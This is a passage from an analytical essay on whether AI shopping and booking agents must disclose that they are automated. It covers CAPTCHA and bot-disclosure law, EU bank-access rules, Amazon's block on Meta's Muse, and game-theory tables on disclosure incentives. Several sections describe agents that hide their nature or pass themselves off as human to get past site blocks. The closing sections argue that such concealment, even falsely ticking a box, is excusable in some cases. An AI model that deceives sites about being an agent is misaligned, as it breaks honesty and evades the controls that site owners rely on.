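### The case about a CAPTCHA

Unlike these cases, *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007) dealt with whether a program may solve a CAPTCHA. RMG sold software that helped ticket brokers buy seats, and Ticketmaster used a CAPTCHA to keep such programs out. Goldman says the facts remain murky, but understands that the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses.

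Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction against RMG in a federal court in California. The judge found that Ticketmaster would probably succeed on its claims under its terms of use and copyright law, including the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. RMG argued that the CAPTCHA regulated ticket sales and didn't protect anything under copyright. The judge disagreed because the ticket pages were copyrighted and users had to pass the CAPTCHA to reach them. The judge did not find that Ticketmaster would probably succeed on its hacking claim, because it hadn't shown the required $5,000 loss.

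On that reasoning, federal copyright law could protect almost any CAPTCHA, because almost any web page contains something under copyright. A diner's agent that solved a puzzle to reach a booking page might break the law even though the diner has no interest in copying the page, because the DMCA has no general exception for harmless purposes.

This seems to stretch a law about copying a long way, and there are reasons to doubt that courts would apply it to a dinner reservation. RMG's case ended in a default judgment, so no appeal court examined the reasoning. In 2004, a federal court in New York held that someone who used another person's valid password without permission hadn't circumvented anything, because they had used the password system as designed. A user whose agent solves a CAPTCHA correctly can make much the same argument.

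*RMG* is also hard to reconcile with the ruling for Perplexity. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, if the person running the software is the visitor, or whether its victory suggests that Amazon can win too, under other laws. He thinks courts may reconcile the cases by looking at how much the software's supplier does. A supplier that relays a broker's requests to avoid blocks, for example, does much more than one that sells a browser. Congress has since passed the BOTS Act, which covers tickets and doesn't depend on copyright.

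### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Several governments require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. Almost all these laws protect people who might mistake a machine for a person, which is a different situation from an AI agent ticking a website's checkbox.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. When the diner's agent fills in a form on a booking site, it interacts with a server. The restaurant's owner may read the booking later, but that is hardly direct interaction.

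If the site turns the agent away and the agent phones the restaurant instead, European law requires the agent's provider to make sure the person who answers knows a machine is calling. The agent could book the same table online without disclosing this.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, comes closer to covering websites because it counts a company as a "person" who can be deceived. But it applies only if someone uses a bot to mislead another person about its artificial identity, so as to deceive them about the content of a communication and thereby encourage a sale or influence a vote. The diner's request for a table at seven is accurate, so it doesn't deceive the restaurant about its content. The law also defines a bot as an automated account where almost none of the activity comes from a person, which doesn't describe an account the diner normally uses by hand.

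An agent that posts fake reviews to sell a product could well break the California law. The difference is the purpose of the deception, and defenders of delegated agents want to draw a similar distinction.

Other laws come closer to requiring a true answer on request. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to say so when the consumer clearly asks. In the diner's case, the consumer has the AI and the business is asking. In California, a 2025 bill called AB 410 proposed to make bots disclose themselves at the start of a conversation and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. A rule like that might cover a checkbox if a court accepted that a company asks a question through its website.

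None of these laws gives the diner's booking site a general right to know that its visitor is automated. Fraud law still applies to agents, but a site usually has to show that it lost something by relying on a false statement. A restaurant that got two paying customers would struggle to show a loss. In practice, a site that wants an enforceable right to know must require visitors to disclose automation in its terms and make sure they agree to those terms.

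### The bargain over bank accounts

Banks had this argument years before shops did. In the 2000s, companies began offering to collect a customer's balances from several banks or pay a shop directly from a bank account. The customer typed their banking password into the company's page, and the company's software logged in as the customer. Banks complained, much as Amazon does, that they couldn't tell who was logging in to the account.

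German banks tried to stop this through their terms, which forbade customers from entering their login codes on such services. In 2016 Germany's competition authority decided that these terms unlawfully restricted competition. The banks had a real security concern, but the terms also protected their own payment services from a cheaper rival.

The EU then set rules through its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and technical standards that took effect in September 2019. A bank must let a licensed company reach a customer's payment account online if the customer agrees, and it can't require the company to sign a contract first. In return, the company must identify itself to the bank every time it connects.

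The identification is much stronger than a user-agent string. The company presents a digital certificate containing its authorization number, the services its licence covers and the name of its regulator. A bank can check the certificate before releasing data. It can refuse access when it has objective evidence of fraud or unauthorized use, but it must then report the refusal to the regulator.

Banks normally provide a separate channel for these companies. Where a bank offers only its ordinary online banking page, EU rules let a company's software keep logging in there for the customer, but the company must now identify itself instead of posing as the customer.

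The rules also limit how often a company that collects account information may check an account. It may check whenever the customer asks, but otherwise no more than four times in 24 hours, unless the customer and the bank agree to more. Under the same limit, an agent that looks for a cancelled table every ten seconds would reach it in half a minute.

They also determine who pays when a payment goes wrong. The bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment promptly, and if the company that started the payment was responsible, that company must compensate the bank. Such companies need insurance or a similar guarantee to cover this. Amazon and Perplexity have no comparable arrangement with each other.

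The bargain has worked, though not smoothly. Britain adopted the same rules while it was in the EU and also made its nine largest banks build to a common standard. By mid-2025 its system had about 15 million users. Elsewhere, companies had to connect to many different interfaces, some of them poor. Banks that couldn't refuse a competitor could still make its service tiresome to use. In 2020 the European Banking Authority told banks that making customers type in their account numbers by hand could be an unlawful obstacle, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed a longer list of forbidden obstacles.

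The United States has come close to a similar arrangement. A 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data, and defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to put this right into practice. Banks would have to share data for free with companies that customers had authorized. Each company would have to identify itself and prove the customer's consent, which would last at most a year. It could not use the customer's password to reach the banks' new data channel.

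Banks sued immediately. They argued, among other things, that a customer's permission doesn't necessarily make a technology company the customer's "representative". The dispute about shopping agents raises a version of the same question. In 2025 the agency changed its mind and began rewriting the rule, and that October a federal court in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing the original in the meantime. By then Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, had agreed to pay JPMorgan Chase for access. Without a binding rule, access depended largely on what each bank was willing to sell.

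The European bargain held because each side got something it couldn't get by itself. Banks could no longer turn payment companies away just for being competitors, so those companies had reason to identify themselves. Banks had to give them access, but they learned who was connecting and could complain to a regulator. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves but keeps the right to refuse them, so an agent that does so mostly becomes easier to block.

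A similar law for AI agents would suit some errands better than others. Requiring a licence might be reasonable for operators whose agents can spend people's money, but it would be a heavy burden on a small developer whose program books restaurant tables. Bank customers also have a claim to access because the bank holds their own money and records, and an Amazon customer could say something similar about past orders and returns. A diner has no such claim to a table that other people want, and may never have used the booking site before. A right modelled on the bank rules would help an agent get into its user's existing account, but it might do nothing for an agent stopped by the checkbox on a restaurant booking site.

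## What disclosure costs the user

The diner's agent has no right to enter the booking site, so the diner may lose the table if the agent is honest. Suppose the restaurant is half empty and the diner would have turned up and paid. The agent admits to being a program when asked, and the site blocks it because the site's owner wants people to see the advertisements. A less scrupulous agent claims to be human and gets the booking. If this happens often, a duty to disclose mostly punishes the agents that obey it, for reasons unrelated to abuse.

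### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and Amazon blocked it within days. Bishop (2026) reported the block on September 20 in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then got a pop-up message that the agent wasn't authorized.

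TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) lists three complaints from Amazon. Amazon said that Muse shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it, that Muse captured customers' login details, and that Amazon hadn't agreed to take part. Amazon had earlier raised the third objection against Comet's assistant too.

Meta says that Muse's AI never sees a user's password, which sits in secure storage in Meta's cloud. TechSpot notes that this partly contradicts Amazon's account, but both could be right, because the customer has still given Meta the password and Amazon has to trust Meta to keep it safe. That worry is reasonable, and it would remain even if Muse identified itself on every page.

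*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Meta, responding to the blocks in general, said that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. This is the delegated-human argument made as business advice. It is only partly true of Amazon, because the customer can still come back and shop without the agent.

### Would Amazon admit an honest agent?

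As of September 14, six days before Bishop's report, Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves, according to ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*, so Meta could have known about the rule. Two other rules could still restrict an agent that identifies itself. An agent must stay out if Amazon has asked it to, and Amazon may limit any agent's access "at our sole discretion".

Sellers face similar rules. Amazon has notified them that their agents must identify themselves and stop when asked. Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* says that since March 4, 2026, Amazon has been able to disable a seller's AI tools immediately, with no appeal.

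It's unclear whether Amazon lets in any outside shopping agent that identifies itself. TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Users have also complained that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the company Instinct can't use the store, according to the Verge report on Slashdot, but these complaints don't show how the agents identified themselves.

Two other facts suggest that a name wouldn't be enough. Amazon asked Meta to leave the store out altogether, and no label on Muse's requests would have satisfied that. Amazon has also repeatedly updated its robots.txt file to keep AI crawlers and agents away from its storefront data, according to Rinehart (2026) in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The file turns away only the programs that obey it.

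(Meta's quiet trial of signed requests, about three weeks after the block, was probably too small to test Amazon's position.)

If Amazon does refuse every outside agent, its identification rule would be a way to enforce a ban. Amazon might still be entitled to know which visitors are agents, since an owner can do little with a right to refuse if it can't tell whom to refuse. But Amazon couldn't fairly present the dispute as being about secrecy, because it would block agents even if they identified themselves.

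### Reasons to refuse

Amazon is one of several companies that restrict agents. Since February 20, 2026, eBay has banned "buy-for-me" agents and AI bots that place orders without human review. Slashdot relays a report that by October, Delta Air Lines was stopping agents from booking tickets, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were keeping them out of customers' accounts, and Yelp was admitting only those that paid for its data licensing programme.

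Some of these refusals are clearly protective. The two banks cite security, and a hijacked agent could do far more damage in a brokerage account than in a restaurant's booking form. Others look commercial. Paying Yelp doesn't make an agent safer, although a contract gives Yelp someone to hold responsible. Neely calls Yelp's rule a price list, and thinks the blocks may turn out to be either a negotiating tactic or the start of a lasting split between sites open to agents and sites closed to them.

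Amazon probably has both kinds of reason. The advertising that agents skip brought in $68 billion last year, around 10% of its revenue. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, as eBay soon will. Siegler concludes in *AI is Breaking the Browser's Back* that Amazon objects only to shopping agents made by somebody else. That objection could be in good faith, because Amazon can inspect and repair its own agent but not Meta's. But Amazon would have a motive to keep out rivals' agents even if they were perfectly secure.

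Whether such a motive leads to a block depends on what refused customers do next. Suppose a shop earns $m$ from a sale and a further $a$ from advertisements when a person visits. If it admits the agent, it earns $m$. If it blocks the agent and a share $r$ of the customers come back to buy by hand, it earns $r(m+a)$ on average. Blocking pays when

$$r > \frac{m}{m+a}.$$

If the shop earns $4 from the sale and $1 from advertisements, it gains by blocking agents when more than 80% of the blocked customers return to shop themselves. Amazon might well expect that, since many of its customers shop there by habit, but a restaurant with a rival next door can't expect it.

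The share who return may also fall over time. Ginzburg (2026) argues in *If you block an AI agent* that agents turned away don't complain and just stop sending customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company and has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, because an agent that can't get into one shop may buy the kettle from another before its user hears about the block.

Companies' principles on access tend to depend on whether they are seeking it or controlling it. Meta wants Amazon to let its agent in, but Rinehart notes that the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's own restrictions on other companies' chatbots in WhatsApp.

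Some refusals depend on who made the agent. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser, Siegler, a *New York Times* subscriber, asked the built-in chatbot about one of the newspaper's articles and was told that ChatGPT couldn't access the site. The newspaper is suing OpenAI. The same request worked in Dia, another company's browser that also used OpenAI's models, and so did pasting the whole article into ChatGPT. The request did the newspaper no more harm in Atlas than in Dia. OpenAI's name made the difference, and a duty of disclosure would require agents to name their maker.

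### Sites that let agents in

Many other shops accept agents. Meta has partnered with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, among others, to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents. Muse launched in Britain in November with eight retail partners, including Sainsbury's and Marks and Spencer, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). Rinehart notes that most retailers haven't excluded agents outright as eBay has, and that Etsy, Wayfair and Target helped Google develop a shared protocol for agents' purchases.

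So a declared agent can get in, at least if its operator is large enough to negotiate partnerships. A small developer whose agent books restaurant tables has no such partnerships.

Some sites require a person only at the final step. Shopify has required buy-for-me agents to include a human review step, and pointed their developers to its own checkout technology. Rinehart reads eBay's ban as total, but if its wording about human review applies to every kind of agent, the ban might not cover one that fills a basket and waits for its user to place the order.

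Even an agent that is let in may not see everything a store sells. Walmart's Agent Gateway, launched in October, connects outside assistants to its store. Meta's agent Muse can't see a customer's Walmart shopping history through it, which is good for privacy (AiSeek, *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). But Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them (Manic, *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, 2026). A customer who asks an agent for the best kettle presumably wants it to look at all the kettles. An undeclared agent using the ordinary website could at least see the same pages as a person.

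Other agents are blocked even though the site never decided to ban them. Neely says that some trip systems built to catch scrapers and fraud. Users have reported that Cars.com and Amtrak stopped working with their agents, but a user can't tell an accidental block from an unannounced ban. Disclosure might help when a block is accidental, because a site that wants an agent's business can make an exception only if it can recognize the agent.

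### Why operators keep quiet

Suppose a booking through an agent is worth $5 to the diner and $3 to the site. If the site knows the visitor is an agent, it can apply a sensible limit or ask for a deposit, which is worth another $1 to the site. An agent that doesn't disclose what it is always gets in, but the site may catch it later and close the diner's account, a risk that costs the diner $1 on average. If the site refuses the agent, the diner eats somewhere else.

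| | Site admits declared agents | Site blocks declared agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declares itself | Diner $5, site $4 | Diner $0, site $0 |
| Agent stays silent | Diner $4, site $3 | Diner $4, site $3 |

An operator does better to declare its agent if the site admits declared agents, and to keep quiet if the site blocks them. Both sides prefer honest entry to silent entry, but they can easily get stuck with silent entry. An operator that starts declaring on its own loses bookings. The site sees no declared agents, so it has little reason to reconsider its ban, and any program it catches was hiding. It comes to suspect every visitor and adds more checks, which mostly annoy human visitors.

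The site has less to lose by going first than the operator does. While no agents are declaring themselves, the site loses nothing by promising to admit those that do, and operators who believe the promise have a reason to disclose their agents. Walmart has done something like this. A site that wants agents' business and objects only to their secrecy should therefore be willing to go first, with limits and perhaps a requirement that agents sign their requests.

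But the table counts every refused diner as a lost booking. If enough of them come back and book by hand, as in the advertising example, the site can earn more than $4 by blocking, and its owner will block every agent that declares itself. Operators then have no honest way to get the booking and can get it only by not declaring their agents. No protocol changes that, because the site's owner already has the necessary information and doesn't want the visitor.

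How common each situation is depends on the share of errands that agents complete when they declare themselves and the share they complete when they don't. If those shares were 30% and 80%, disclosure would cause half of all errands to fail. If they were 75% and 80%, the objection would hardly matter. The reports of blocked agents name companies and pass on users' complaints, so neither share can be calculated from them. Measuring both would require sending the same agent on the same errands to the same sites, declaring itself on one run and not on the other. Cloudflare's test of Perplexity is a little like this, but Cloudflare had set up the block itself.

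### A right to enter in exchange for a name

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas propose changing the incentives by law. In their essay *Why Can't Your AI Agent Book a Flight?*, which Rinehart summarizes, they argue that users should have a legal right to deploy an agent if it works through the user's own browser and login, acts only at the user's direction, identifies itself as an agent acting for a specific user, and collects no more data than the transaction needs.

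This would give agents a reason to identify themselves, because the name that now gets an agent blocked would be part of what entitles it to enter. It resembles the European arrangement for access to bank accounts. But it would help fewer agents than it might seem to. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so it would fail the first condition even if it identified itself. Comet's assistant runs in the user's browser but would have to start giving its name.

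Rinehart objects that such a right would override private contracts and force companies to re-engineer their systems before anyone has settled the standards. The objection about contracts is fair, but the one about engineering seems weaker, since an agent in the user's own browser uses existing pages and the site would mainly have to stop blocking it. Rinehart also says that human travel agents owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. That's a good reason to regulate operators, but the duty protects the customer, so it does little to justify a shop's refusal.

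His best objection is the familiar one about scale. None of the four conditions limits how many requests an agent makes, so an agent that checked for a cancelled restaurant booking every ten seconds could meet all of them. A right of entry would have to let sites limit requests, and someone would have to stop sites from setting that limit at zero.

Rinehart would rather allow experiments than settle on one approach now. That seems sensible for shops. If Amazon turns Muse away and Walmart lets it in, customers can show which policy they prefer.

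### When there is nowhere else to go

Defenders of disclosure reply that being refused doesn't entitle anyone to deceive. A customer whom a shop won't serve may be right that the shop is being petty, but that doesn't give them the right to come back in disguise. A diner whose agent is turned away loses a few minutes or eats elsewhere.

An honest refusal is also useful because it is visible. Muse's users could see from Amazon's pop-up who had shut them out, so they could complain or shop elsewhere. When agents get in unnoticed, the site doesn't learn how many of its customers want to use them. But each user bears the whole burden of being refused and gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the policy changes, so appeals to the common good probably won't persuade many operators.

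The reply is a convincing argument against giving a false answer, but a less convincing one against staying silent. If the owner has shown no concern about automation, the risk of being blocked for no good reason gives an agent one more reason not to identify itself unasked. Once the owner has asked, that risk doesn't excuse concealment on an errand like the diner's.

A refusal is harder to defend to someone who can't go elsewhere. A learner driver in Britain, for example, can't take the driving test with a competing agency. Most learners whose agents are refused can still book the test themselves, so the agency has refused only their method of booking. But if a learner can't manage the booking alone, refusing the agent amounts to refusing the learner. The same is true of a blind person who can't get past a visual puzzle.

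In such cases the usual reasons against deception are much weaker. If a blind person can only file a benefits claim through a form behind a picture puzzle, an agent that solves the puzzle without disclosing itself takes nothing from anyone, and even falsely ticking a box seems excusable. Booking a scarce appointment is less straightforward, because another learner loses the slot. At a bank, hostile text could redirect the agent, which endangers a blind customer as much as anyone else. The bank therefore still has a reason to refuse the agent, and the customer needs a safer route more than a way to hide the agent.

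An exception for these users is difficult to build into a product. The operator usually can't tell who has no alternative, and asking people to prove a disability before their agent will help them would be intrusive. If the agent hides that it is an agent whenever its user claims to have no other way in, many people who are just busy will make the claim. The responsibility fits better with the office that runs the form, which knows that its users can't go to a competitor and can admit declared agents or have somebody answer the telephone.
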